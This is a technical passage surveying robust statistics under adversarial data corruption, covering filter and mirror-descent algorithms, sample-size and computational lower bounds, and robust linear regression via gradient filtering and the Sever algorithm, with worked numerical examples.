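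The analysis covers four algorithms, each computing one top eigenvector per step. Three are versions of mirror descent, which follows the gradient but adds a penalty for moving far from the current weights. These three differ in how they measure distance. The table shows how quickly the error from stopping after T steps shrinks as T grows. This error applies to averages of the weights over many steps and is in addition to the statistical error.

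| Algorithm | How it measures a change in the weights | Error in the mean | Excess top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic mirror descent (Hedge) | Kullback–Leibler divergence | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| Projected subgradient method | Euclidean distance between weights | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| Multiplicative weights | Kullback–Leibler divergence | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| Mean-induced mirror descent | Mainly by how far the weighted mean moves | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1) |

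According to these bounds, reducing the error in the mean tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps with the first three algorithms and 100 times as many with mean-induced mirror descent. However, each of its steps requires solving a quadratic programme over all n weights, and its tuning depends on the largest directional variance.

Apart from that tuning, the algorithms work without information about how heavy the tails are. If the clean data have more than two bounded moments, the same run achieves the smaller error that those moments permit, provided the covariance is known or is σ²I with σ unknown. When σ is unknown, the algorithm does not need to subtract σ²I, because adding the same variance in every direction does not change which direction has the most. For a general unknown covariance, the guaranteed error is still of order √(ε‖Σ‖).

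Oliveira and colleagues also tested the limit numerically, on 500 Gaussian points in 5 or 10 dimensions with all the outliers at one spot 3 units from the mean. Up to ε = 0.3, all four algorithms came close to the average of the surviving clean points. All four broke down between 0.3 and 0.4, and at 0.4 only mean-induced mirror descent still had a smaller error than the plain average. This agrees with the theory, but bad stationary points were not the only cause. At ε = 0.45 and above, the algorithms found weights for which the covariance had a smaller top eigenvalue than that of the clean data, but the estimated mean was still far off. The optimisation had succeeded, but the outliers had no spread of their own, so keeping them was the best way to make the eigenvalue small.

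### Between one third and one half

The limit of 1/3 applies to methods that centre the scores on the weighted mean. Hopkins and colleagues describe a filter that uses the median of the projections onto v instead, and it tolerates any ε below 1/2. The inliers are a majority, so the median stays within √(λ₀/(1/2 − ε)) of their mean along v, however far out the outliers are. In the example with 60% of the data at 0 and 40% at 10, the median is 0, so the inliers score 0 and the outliers score 100. The filter removes every outlier in one step.

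The price is a higher stopping threshold, which must allow for the error in the median. It is

(16/7) · λ₀ · (1 + 1/(1/2 − ε)),

or 25λ₀ at ε = 0.4 and 231λ₀ at ε = 0.49. As a result, the error bound grows faster than necessary near 1/2. The best possible error is of order σ√ε/√(1 − 2ε). According to Chen and colleagues, the median-centred filter guarantees σ√ε/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2), and a filter variant by Zhu and colleagues guarantees σ√ε/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the factor that multiplies σ√ε in each case, without constants.

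| ε | Best possible | Zhu and colleagues' variant | Median-centred filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.45 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.49 | 7.1 | 50 | 354 |

Zhu and colleagues had asked whether an efficient algorithm could match the best possible order for every ε below 1/2, and Chen and colleagues' 2024 algorithm does. It treats the clean sample as unknown and uses polynomial equations and inequalities to require that the sample agree with the observed data on a fraction 1 − ε of the points and have a bounded covariance. Solving such a system exactly is intractable in general, so the algorithm uses the sum-of-squares method, which solves a relaxed version by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. The relaxed solution is still accurate if the proof that any exact solution has a mean close to μ uses only simple inequalities,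 each of which holds because a certain low-degree polynomial is a sum of squares.

Chen and colleagues start their proof from the fraction of points on which a solution and the true clean sample must agree, which is at least 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.49 this is only 2% of the points, but it is enough to keep the two means within the optimal distance of each other. Earlier proofs of this kind started from the fraction on which the two may differ, which is up to 2ε and gives very little information near ε = 1/2.

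The sum-of-squares method runs in time polynomial in n, but takes much longer than a filter. A filter stores one weight per point, while even the simplest sum-of-squares relaxation has a variable for every pair of unknowns. With 40,000 points, the pairs of points alone require about 800 million variables. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, the method also achieves the optimal order of error when ε is near 1/2, but the running time and the number of samples then grow polynomially with an exponent that increases with log(1/(1 − 2ε)).

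## How many samples are needed, and where computation sets the limit

More samples reduce the sampling error, which is of order √(d/n) for data with covariance I, but not the error from corruption. Once the two errors are equal, more samples can at most halve their total, so the number of samples an estimator needs usually means the n at which they are equal.

### Matching the two errors

Under a covariance bound with σ = 1, the error from corruption is of order √ε. The sampling error, of order √(d/n), falls to this level at n = d/ε. For sub-Gaussian data with covariance I, the error from corruption is only of order ε√(log(1/ε)), and the sampling error matches it at n = d/(ε² log(1/ε)). Most papers round this up to d/ε², where the sampling error is ε. The table gives the values for d = 400 and ε = 0.05, without constants.

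| Assumption on the clean data | Error from corruption | Samples that make the sampling error equal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε = 0.22 | d/ε = 8,000 |
| Sub-Gaussian, covariance I | ε√(log(1/ε)) = 0.087 | d/(ε² log(1/ε)) ≈ 53,000 |
| Gaussian, covariance I | ε = 0.05 | d/ε² = 160,000 |

At ε = 0.01, the first row rises to 40,000 samples and the last to 4 million.

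No estimator can succeed with a smaller order of samples, because the sampling error is √(d/n) even on clean data. A filter also needs this many samples for its certificate. In the earlier example with 8,000 points, the inliers' sample variance of up to about 1.5 was harmless because the stopping threshold was 4. But to reach the smaller error, a filter must detect an excess variance of order ε log(1/ε), which is 0.15 here, and sampling alone produces an excess of up to about 0.5. With 160,000 points, the sample variance stays between about 0.9 and 1.1.

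### Where the logarithm enters

In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a filter succeeds with probability 9/10 given on the order of (d/ε) log d samples under a covariance bound, or d/ε² times a power of log(d/ε) in the sub-Gaussian case. For d = 400 and ε = 0.05, the log d factor is about 6 and raises the first bound from 8,000 to 48,000 samples, ignoring constants.

Under a covariance bound, the logarithmic factor in the sample size comes from the largest eigenvalue of the clean sample's covariance matrix. Consider a distribution that puts each point 20 units from the mean along one of 400 coordinate axes, with the axis and sign chosen at random. The variance is 1 in every direction. In a sample of 400 points, each axis gets one point on average, but the axis with the most points gets about five, and the sample variance along it is about 5. With a million axes and a million points,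 the fullest axis gets about nine. In d dimensions, keeping the fullest axis within a constant factor of the average requires order log d points per axis.

But a filter may discard some points. In the sample of 400, deleting about 2% of them leaves no axis with more than three points, and the same fraction is enough with a million axes. The logarithm is therefore not inherent to the problem. In 2026, Oliveira and colleagues proved that reweighting algorithms do not need it for any distribution with a covariance bound.

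### The probability of failure

The bounds so far allow a fixed chance of failure, such as one in ten. If failure must be much rarer, heavy-tailed data make estimation harder even without an adversary. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under ℓp Norms*, note that the ordinary average of clean data with covariance I has an expected Euclidean error of at most √(d/n), however heavy the tails. Robust estimators improve on the average only in the rare cases where its error is large.

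Let δ now be the probability that an estimate misses its error bound, rather than the tolerance in the definition of stability. For the ordinary average, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of √(d/(nδ)). With d = 400, n = 40,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 100, a thousand times the typical error. For Gaussian data the error is only of order

√(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n),

which is 0.1 + 0.02. Statisticians call this a sub-Gaussian rate. The second term does not contain d because the length of the error vector fluctuates no more than a single coordinate does.

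Some distributions reach Chebyshev's bound. Suppose one draw in 40 billion lands 4 million units from the mean along a random axis, and all other draws equal the mean. The variance in every direction is then 1. A sample of 40,000 contains such a point with probability 10⁻⁶, and that point moves the average by 100.

A filter would remove it. The stable subset whose existence Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2020 covers such cases in general. With probability 1 − δ, it omits only a fraction of order ε + log(1/δ)/n of the clean sample, and the omitted points count as outliers. For δ = 10⁻⁶, log(1/δ) is about 14, so the filter must tolerate some 14 extra outliers, up to a constant, on top of the adversary's 2,000. Because

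√(ε + log(1/δ)/n) ≤ √ε + √(log(1/δ)/n),

these extra outliers add exactly the second term of the sub-Gaussian rate. In the example the left-hand side is 0.2244, compared with √ε = 0.2236.

The filter therefore handles heavy tails and corruption with the same steps. Lugosi and Mendelson achieved the optimal rate with a multivariate trimmed mean that takes exponential time, and asked whether an efficient algorithm could match it. The filter matches it up to a factor of √(log r) in the sampling term, where r is the effective rank.

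Hopkins and colleagues independently found the same connection. They proved that both problems reduce to finding capped weights for which the weighted data's covariance has a small top eigenvalue. The problems are linked because two definitions of a centre are equivalent. One is a point around which some capped weighting has a small variance in every direction. The other, which Lugosi and Mendelson had used for heavy tails, is a point that lies close to most of the data in every direction.

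### Averaging in groups before filtering

The older method for handling heavy tails is the median of means, which splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so that a rare distant point distorts the average of only one group. This gives a sub-Gaussian rate when estimating a single number, but taking the median of each coordinate separately in high dimensions does not. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, some distribution with covariance I produces an error of at least order √(d log(1/δ)/(n log log(1/δ))) with probability above δ. The logarithm now multiplies the dimension. In the example, this gives about 0.23 instead of 0.12, ignoring constants.

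Diakonikolas and colleagues instead apply the filter to the group averages. Suppose ε = 0.001, so that 40 of the 40,000 points are outliers, and split the data at random into 4,000 groups of ten. At most 1% of the groups contain an outlier, and a clean group's average has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The filter's error is then of order √(0.01 × 0.1) = √0.001 ≈ 0.032, the same as without grouping. In general, groups of m points multiply the corrupted fraction by at most m and divide the variance by m, so the two effects cancel. Grouping removed the factor √(log r) and gave the first efficient algorithm with an exactly sub-Gaussian rate under strong contamination.

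Grouping has two drawbacks. The number of groups must be a large multiple of the number of outliers, which limits the group size. At ε = 0.05, even groups of two can leave 10% of the averages corrupted. Grouping also loses most of the benefit of lighter tails. For Gaussian data with covariance I and ε = 0.001, filtering the individual points gives an error of order 0.0026, compared with 0.0068 for groups of ten, which leave up to 1% of the averages corrupted. At ε = 0.00001, groups of 1,000 also leave up to 1% corrupted, and the error is of order 0.000034 for individual points and 0.00068 for groups. The error with grouping therefore falls only tenfold when ε falls a hundredfold, in proportion to √ε.

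### Replacing the dimension by the effective rank

When the variance differs between directions, the sampling error √(tr(Σ)/n) equals √(ε‖Σ‖) at n = r/ε, where r is the effective rank tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖. If the variance along the k-th axis is 1/k, the effective rank is 6.6 in 400 dimensions and 14.4 in a million, so at ε = 0.05, r/ε rises only from about 130 to 290. Rates that depend on r instead of d are called dimension-free.

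Oliveira and colleagues put these parts together in 2026. For every p ≥ 2 for which the clean data have bounded p-th moments, the target error is of order

√(tr(Σ)/n) + ‖Σ‖^(1/2) √(log(1/δ)/n) + ν_p ε^(1−1/p).

Here ν_p is the largest value of (E|v·(X − μ)|ᵖ)^(1/p) over all directions v, and δ is the failure probability. The first term is the sampling error, the second is the extra error from requiring a small failure probability, and the third is the error from corruption. Since ν₂ = ‖Σ‖^(1/2), setting p = 2 gives the rate under a covariance bound. For N(μ, I) with d = 400, n = 40,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first two terms are 0.1 and 0.02. The third is 0.22 for p = 2 and 0.14 for p = 4.

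At p = 2, efficient algorithms attain this rate for any covariance. For larger p, the reweighting algorithms described earlier attain it if Σ is known or a multiple of the identity. Earlier proofs for efficient reweighting did not cover p between 2 and 4 and lost a factor of √(log d) in the sampling error. For any other unknown Σ, an additional term √(ε‖Σ‖) cancels the gain from higher moments. Given an estimate of Σ with spectral-norm error of order τ, the additional term is √(ετ). The difficulty is therefore estimating the covariance from corrupted data.

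### How an unknown covariance hides outliers

An adversary can use outliers to supply variance that the clean data lack. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian, with mean −0.09 and variance 0.21 along a hidden direction v, and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. The adversary replaces 4% of the points with points at 3.5 along v and another 1% with points at −5.5. In the perpendicular directions, the outliers are distributed like the clean data. The corrupted data projected onto v then have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, up to rounding, which match those of N(0, 1).

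A filter stops with an error of 0.09 because the variance is 1 in every direction. An analyst who knew that the variance along v should be 0.21 would notice the excess, and one who knew v would see three separate clumps in a histogram along v. But neither the mean nor the covariance of the data reveals v. The error scales as √ε, because a hundredth as many outliers, placed about ten times as far out, shift the mean by a tenth as much.

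### How statistical-query lower bounds work

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm accesses data only by submitting a bounded function and receiving the function's average over the distribution, with an error of up to some tolerance t. Estimating one such average from data takes about 1/t² samples. Most known methods can be implemented using only such averages. For example, a filter needs only means, variances and the fraction of points beyond a threshold.

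Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, developed the standard way to prove that SQ algorithms must fail. As in the example above, there is a hidden direction v, here chosen from exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. If the projection onto v matches the first m moments of N(0, 1), two such distributions with hidden directions v and v′ have a correlation of order (v·v′)^(m+1), measured relative to N(0, I). Random directions in d dimensions have |v·v′| of about 1/√d, so with three matching moments the correlation is about 1/d². A query can then detect only a tiny fraction of the possible directions unless its tolerance is below the square root of this correlation, about 1/d. The algorithm must therefore either make exponentially many queries or use a tolerance that takes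 about d² samples to achieve, which is 160,000 for d = 400 and 100 million for d = 10,000.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart applied the method to estimating a covariance matrix in spectral norm from corrupted Gaussian data. An exponential-time algorithm can reach a fixed accuracy with order d samples, while the efficient algorithms they knew of used about d². According to Oliveira and colleagues, such bounds also suggest that no efficient SQ algorithm with fewer than about d² samples can avoid the error term √(ε‖Σ‖) in mean estimation, even when higher moments are bounded.

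The lower bounds need no unproved hypothesis, but they apply only to SQ algorithms. Gaussian elimination, the classic method outside this class, quickly learns parity functions by solving linear equations exactly, while no efficient SQ algorithm can learn them. Nobody has found a comparable method for robust mean estimation. The bounds reflect limits on running time rather than on the information in the samples, since an SQ algorithm with exponentially many queries can succeed with order d samples.

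For a Gaussian with known covariance, the same technique shows that polynomial-time SQ algorithms can achieve essentially no better than an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) when the adversary may change the distribution by ε in total variation. The Tukey median achieves an error of order ε. Ignoring constants, this is smaller by a factor of √(log(1/ε)), which is about 1.7 at ε = 0.05.

### What d² samples make possible

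With enough data, an efficient algorithm can estimate the covariance Σ first and then filter as if it were known. Subtracting the points in pairs removes the unknown mean, but it halves the sample and can up to double ε. The products of pairs of coordinates of each difference form a vector with about d² entries. The mean of this vector is proportional to Σ, and a filter can estimate it. For Gaussian data, Σ also determines the covariance of these products, so the algorithm can improve its estimate in stages.

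For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that order d²/ε² samples, up to logarithms, are enough to estimate Σ with relative error of order ε log(1/ε). Putting τ = ε log(1/ε)‖Σ‖ into √(ετ) gives an error in the mean of order ε√(log(1/ε)), as with a known covariance. For d = 400 and ε = 0.05, d²/ε² is 64 million, compared with 160,000 samples when the covariance is known. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, 2026) cites a method of Novikov's that achieves the same relative error with a similar number of samples for elliptical distributions, which can have much heavier tails.

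For small ε, a rougher covariance estimate may take far fewer than d² samples. The SQ bound for covariance estimation applies only when ε is at least of order 1/log d. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 algorithm that estimates the covariance in relative spectral norm from about ε²d² + d samples, up to small powers of d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this formula gives 260,000 samples, compared with 100 million for d². Tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data fail with fewer than about ε²d² samples, which is evidence that this many are necessary.

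Not knowing the covariance Σ increases the error more when the error in each direction is measured in units of that direction's standard deviation. With about d samples, the known efficient algorithms have an error of order √(εκ) in these units, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For ε = 0.05 and κ = 100, √(εκ) is about 2.2 standard deviations. Rescaling the axes does not change the Tukey median's error in these units, so its error on Gaussian data stays of order ε, but computing it takes exponential time.

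### The sum-of-squares route

Another way to reduce the error below √ε is to use higher moments directly. A filter can check a variance bound in every direction by computing one eigenvalue, but no efficient method is known for finding the direction with the largest fourth moment. Sum-of-squares algorithms avoid this search if the moments are certifiable, meaning that the moment bound minus the p-th moment along a direction v is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. Hopkins and Li name product distributions and strongly log-concave distributions as examples, and Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues proved in 2024 that all sub-Gaussian distributions have certifiable moments.

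For these distributions, efficient algorithms achieve an error of order ν_p ε^(1−1/p) without knowing Σ. They need d^O(p) samples, so the exponent of d grows in proportion to p. The computation also grows quickly. For d = 400, a table of all fourth moments has 400⁴ entries, or about 26 billion.

### Evidence from small-set expansion

Hopkins and Li gave evidence in 2019 that efficient algorithms cannot exploit bounded fourth moments when the bound is not certifiable, even with polynomially many samples. SQ lower bounds cannot show this, because an SQ algorithm achieves the optimal error with polynomially many queries. The only known way to process the answers to those queries takes exponential time, but the SQ framework does not count processing time.

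Their starting point is the small-set expansion problem on graphs. The expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that one step of a random walk from a random vertex in the set leaves the set. The problem is to decide whether some set containing a fraction η of the vertices has expansion close to 0, or every set of that size has expansion close to 1. Raghavendra and Steurer's small-set expansion hypothesis is that this problem is NP-hard when η is small enough.

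Hopkins and Li turn each vertex of the graph into a data point, using eigenvectors of the random walk as coordinates. These points have variance 1 in every direction, so the top eigenvalue gives no information. If the walk tends to stay inside some small set of vertices, the points for that set lie far out on the same side, and deleting them moves the mean by at least 0.4√η. If every small set has expansion close to 1, deleting any η fraction of the points moves the mean by at most s√η, for an arbitrarily small constant s. An efficient test that distinguished these two kinds of dataset would therefore solve the small-set expansion problem. A similar reduction shows that it is equally hard to distinguish data whose moments up to the p-th are all of sub-Gaussian size from data with one much larger moment.

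These two results concern checking a property of a dataset, which existing algorithms do as a step towards estimating the mean. An estimator that skipped this step could still succeed. Hopkins and Li also prove one theorem about estimation itself. Unless P = NP, an efficient algorithm with error below order √ε for all sufficiently resilient distributions would refute a stronger, "unique" version of the hypothesis. In this version, the graph either has no trapping set or has one such that every comparable set disjoint from it has expansion close to 1. Hopkins and Li introduced this hypothesis themselves and know of no method that could refute it.

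Both kinds of result are worst-case. They suggest that no efficient algorithm works for every distribution with the stated moments or resilience, but they do not rule out better algorithms for particular families, such as the certifiable ones.

The hypothesis was still open in November 2026. In October the company OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of its close relative, the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. The theorem, which *What the Machine Invented* (2026) states in full, makes it NP-hard to distinguish systems of certain two-variable constraints that are almost completely satisfiable from systems in which only a tiny fraction can hold at once. Raghavendra and Steurer had shown that their hypothesis implies this conjecture, but the reverse implication is not known. *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms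 for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) and *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), both from November, still treat small-set expansion as a hypothesis. (The "unique" version that Hopkins and Li use has no connection with unique games beyond the name.)

Standard hypotheses of this kind can be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that later in October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to derive many hardness results. This result does not refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, which is a separate claim. Refuting that hypothesis would remove the evidence against efficient checking but would not automatically give a better estimator. A proof of the hypothesis would rule out efficient checking unless P = NP, but would leave open whether an efficient estimator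 could work without such checking.

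## Regression by filtering gradients

In linear regression, each data point is a pair: an input x, which is a vector of d numbers, and a single response y. The input might hold d measurements for a hospital patient, and the response might be the length of the patient's stay. The clean data follow

y = x·β + z,

where β is an unknown vector of coefficients and z is noise, independent of x, with mean 0. In regression, σ² stands for the variance of this noise, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, which have mean zero unless stated otherwise. The adversary sees all n pairs and replaces up to εn of them, choosing both the inputs and the responses.

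Filters can estimate β from corrupted data because regression can be reduced to estimating the mean of a set of vectors. For any guess w, each data point's vector is the gradient of its squared error at w. On clean data, the average gradient is zero only at w = β, and elsewhere it gives a direction in which to improve the guess.

### One extreme input

Least squares picks the w that minimises the average of (y − x·w)². With a single input coordinate, the fitted slope is Σxy/Σx². Suppose 10,000 clean points have inputs with variance 1 and the true slope is 1. One outlier at x = 1,000 and y = 0 adds a million to Σx² and nothing to Σxy, so the fitted slope falls from 1 to 10,000/1,010,000 ≈ 0.01.

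Minimising the average of |y − x·w| instead protects against extreme responses but not against extreme inputs. The fitted slope is then a median of the ratios y/x, weighted by |x|. The clean weights add up to about 8,000, so a single outlier at x = 10,000 outweighs them all, and the adversary can choose any slope. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, recall that the same weakness affects Huber regression, which squares small errors and takes the absolute value of large ones. Several efficient methods withstand an adversary who can change only the responses, but they don't protect against one who can also change the inputs.

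An input of 10,000 is easy to spot. As in mean estimation, outliers at an ordinary distance are harder to find. Take 40,000 points with inputs from N(0, I) in 400 dimensions, noise of variance 1, and β equal to a vector v of length one. The adversary replaces 5% of the points with x = 20v and y = 0. Both values are unremarkable, since clean inputs also have length 20 and clean responses are centred on 0. Along v, the least-squares coefficient becomes

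0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 20²) ≈ 0.045

instead of 1. The outliers' errors at this fit are about 0.9 in size, while clean points have errors with a standard deviation of 1.4. A rule that discards points with large errors would therefore remove only clean data.

### Why bounding the covariance of the inputs is not enough

For mean estimation, a covariance bound limits the harm from deleting an ε-fraction of the data. For regression it does not. Suppose a single input is 0 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise ±1/√ε, so that its variance is 1, and suppose there is no noise. Only the nonzero inputs carry information about β. An adversary who replaces them with points at x = 0 and y = 0 removes all of it, and β could be 1 or a million. (As before, the probability should strictly be slightly below ε.)

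Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove this with two populations. In both, x is 0 with probability 1 − ε and heavy-tailed otherwise. The responses are y = x in one population and y = −x in the other. The populations are within total variation distance ε, yet their slopes differ by 2 however small ε is. Even without an adversary, rare inputs can make the slope impossible to estimate from a sample. If an input is ±2,000 with probability one in four million and otherwise 0, its variance is 1, but 99% of clean samples of 40,000 points contain only zero inputs.

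To recover a coefficient, the remaining inputs must still vary in its direction. That requires a limit on how much of the variance the rarest ε-fraction of inputs can carry. The usual condition bounds the fourth moment in every direction v:

E(v·x)⁴ ≤ K (E(v·x)²)²,

for some constant K. Bakshi and Prasad call the general version, with higher even moments, hypercontractivity. A Gaussian satisfies the condition above with K = 3, whatever its covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an ε-fraction of the inputs can then carry at most a share √(Kε) of the variance in any direction. For K = 3 and ε = 0.05 this is 39%, so at least 61% remains after any deletion. In the example with inputs of ±1/√ε, K is 1/ε and the share is 100%.

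*Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the weakest condition under which anyone knows how to do robust regression. It still allows fairly heavy tails, such as those of Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

### From regression to mean estimation

The gradient of ½(y − x·w)² with respect to w is

g = x(x·w − y) = x(x·(w − β)) − xz.

The noise is independent of the inputs and has mean 0, so the population average of g is Σ(w − β).

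A filter also needs a bound on the covariance of the gradients. In a direction v, the variance of v·g is at most

E[(v·x)²(x·(w − β))²] + σ²E(v·x)².

The second term needs only a bound on the inputs' covariance. The first contains a product of four input values, so Diakonikolas and Kane bound it with the fourth-moment condition. Scale the inputs so that their largest directional variance is 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the first term is then at most K‖w − β‖², and the variance of the gradients in any direction is at most

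K‖w − β‖² + σ².

From an ε-corrupted sample that is large enough, a filter can therefore estimate the average gradient with an error of at most

A√ε(‖w − β‖ + σ),

where A is a constant that depends on K. The closer w is to β, the more accurate the estimate.

If Σ is the identity matrix, β equals the mean of xy, so one could estimate β by filtering the vectors xy once. This is the same as estimating the gradient at w = 0, so the error is of order √ε(‖β‖ + σ). If all 400 coefficients equal 1, ‖β‖ = 20. For Gaussian inputs with σ = 1, the variance of xy along β is then 2 × 400 + 1 = 801. At ε = 0.05, the error is of order √(0.05 × 801) ≈ 6.3, compared with σ√ε ≈ 0.22.

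### Robust gradient descent

The remedy is to repeat the estimate from a better starting point. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, and the *Sever* paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues independently proposed ordinary gradient descent with a robust estimate ĝ of the average gradient at each step:

w ← w − ĝ.

If Σ = I, the true average gradient is w − β, and subtracting it would lead to β in one step. With the estimate, the new distance from β is just the error in ĝ, so

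new distance ≤ A√ε(old distance + σ).

Suppose A√ε = 1/4, σ = 1 and the starting distance is 20. The bound falls to 5.25, then 1.56, 0.64 and 0.41, and approaches 1/3. In general, it approaches A√εσ/(1 − A√ε), which is of order σ√ε and does not depend on the size of β.

In the attack with outliers at x = 20v and y = 0, the outliers' gradients are zero at w = 0, so the first step includes them in the average and moves w to about 0.95v. There, each outlier has a gradient of 20 × 20 × 0.95 = 380 along v, which raises the gradients' variance in that direction to nearly 7,000. The filter then removes all the outliers, and the second step brings w close to v.

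The filter's stopping threshold has to shrink as w approaches β, because the clean gradients vary less. An analyst who knows ε but not the distance from w to β can use a method that needs no threshold, such as minimising the top eigenvalue over capped weights.

Prasad and colleagues worked under Huber's model and estimated the gradients with the halving method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, so their error contains a factor √(log d). Their proof also uses fresh data for each gradient step, because w would otherwise depend on the points whose gradients the algorithm averages. They regard this as a convenience for the proof that is unlikely to be necessary in practice.

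No estimator can guarantee an error below order σ√ε if the noise has only a bounded variance and the regression may include an intercept. An intercept is the coefficient of an input that always equals 1. Estimating it with no other inputs is mean estimation. If the noise also has a bounded fourth moment and is independent of the inputs, Bakshi and Prasad show that the best possible error is of order σε^(3/4), or 0.032σ instead of 0.1σ at ε = 0.01. Their efficient algorithm uses the slower sum-of-squares method. If the noise may depend on the inputs, the best order is again σ√ε.

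### When some directions vary much less than others

Let the largest eigenvalue of Σ be 1 and the smallest 1/κ, so that κ is the condition number. A step of robust gradient descent now gives

new w − β = (I − Σ)(w − β) − e,

where e is the error in the estimated gradient. The matrix I − Σ shrinks the distance along every eigenvector, but only by a factor of 1 − 1/κ in the direction where the inputs vary least. Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time*, combine this with the bound on e:

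new distance ≤ (1 − 1/κ + A√ε) × old distance + A√εσ.

The bound shrinks only if A√ε is below 1/κ, so √ε·κ must be small. If A√ε is at most 1/(2κ), the distance falls to at most 2Aκσ√ε after a number of steps proportional to κ, up to a logarithmic factor.

The condition is restrictive. Ignoring constants, κ = 10 requires ε below 1%, and κ = 100 requires ε below 0.01%, or four points out of 40,000. Even weak correlations can produce a large κ. In the earlier example of 400 coordinates with pairwise correlations of 0.05, κ is 22, so ε must be below about 0.2%.

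This happens because the gradient is weakest in the directions where the inputs vary least. Suppose κ = 100 and w differs from β by 1 in the direction of least variance. The true gradient has length 0.01, but at ε = 0.01 the bound on the estimate's error is 0.1A even without noise. The estimated gradient could then point away from β.

The bound is pessimistic in this example because the small variance that weakens the gradient also makes the gradients of individual points vary less. Jambulapati and colleagues use this fact in a method that needs only εκ to be small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that some dependence on κ is unavoidable when the error is the Euclidean distance ‖w − β‖. If an input hardly varies, its coefficient has little effect on the responses, so even a large error in the coefficient is hard to detect.

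If Σ were known, one could rescale the inputs to make κ equal to 1. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) describes a related approach that robustly estimates second derivatives as well as gradients. For squared error, the matrix of second derivatives is Σ, so this approach involves estimating a covariance matrix from corrupted data.

### Sever

Robust gradient descent runs a filter at every step, although most of those filters remove few points or none. Sever, the main algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, saves work by fitting the model completely before it filters. It then removes points whose gradients are outliers and fits again. In pseudocode for regression, with s² as a bound on the variance of the clean gradients in any direction and C as a constant:

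```
function SEVER(data, s², C)
    S ← all data points
    repeat
        w    ← least-squares fit to S
        for each i in S:  gᵢ ← xᵢ(xᵢ·w − yᵢ)
        m    ← mean of the gᵢ
        λ, v ← top eigenvalue and eigenvector of the covariance of the gᵢ
        if λ ≤ C·s² then return w
        S ← points left after the filter's random threshold on the scores of the gᵢ along v
```

At a least-squares fit, the outliers' gradients cancel those of the clean points, so the average gradient m is zero. In the example attack, the fit is at 0.045v. Along v, the clean gradients there average about −0.95, each outlier's gradient is about 18, and the variance of all the gradients is about 20, compared with 2.8 for the clean points alone. The outliers have 82% of the total score, so on average the filter removes between four and five outliers for every clean point. Once the outliers are gone, least squares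 recovers β up to a sampling error of about 0.1.

The outliers are still detectable when there are fewer of them. With 500 instead of 2,000, the fit moves only to 0.16v, so its error is still 0.84. But each outlier now has a gradient of 66, and the variance along v rises to about 57.

Sever's guarantee follows from the certificate for mean estimation. When the algorithm stops, the covariance of the remaining points' gradients has a small top eigenvalue, so the average of these gradients is within order s√ε of the population's average gradient at w. The remaining points' average gradient is zero, so the population's average gradient is of order s√ε.

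The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues covers any differentiable loss and any fitting method that makes the average gradient nearly zero. It assumes that some set of at least (1 − ε)n good points meets two conditions at every w in the search region:

1. The gradients of the good points have variance at most s² in every direction.
2. Their average is within s√ε of the population's average gradient.

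With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a w at which the population gradient is of order s√ε, plus any inaccuracy in the fitting method. This holds even if the loss is not convex, but in that case a small gradient does not guarantee a good fit.

In regression the population's gradient is Σ(w − β), whose length is at least ‖w − β‖/κ, so the distance from w to β is at most of order κs√ε. But s grows with that distance, so Diakonikolas and colleagues run Sever repeatedly. They start with a ball of radius r that contains β and set s of order r + σ. The result lies within order κ√ε(r + σ) of β, which gives a smaller ball for the next run. If κ√ε is small enough, each run at least halves the radius until it is of order κσ√ε. Sever therefore needs the same condition as robust gradient descent, although it takes no gradient steps of its own.

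For logistic regression and support vector machines, which sort data into two classes, the gradient is the input x multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A bound on the inputs' covariance therefore also bounds the gradients' covariance, without any bound on fourth moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the expected loss is within about ε^(1/4) of the minimum, given about d/ε samples and inputs that rarely fall close to any one hyperplane. The guarantee does not cover error in the coefficients.

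### From d⁵ samples to d

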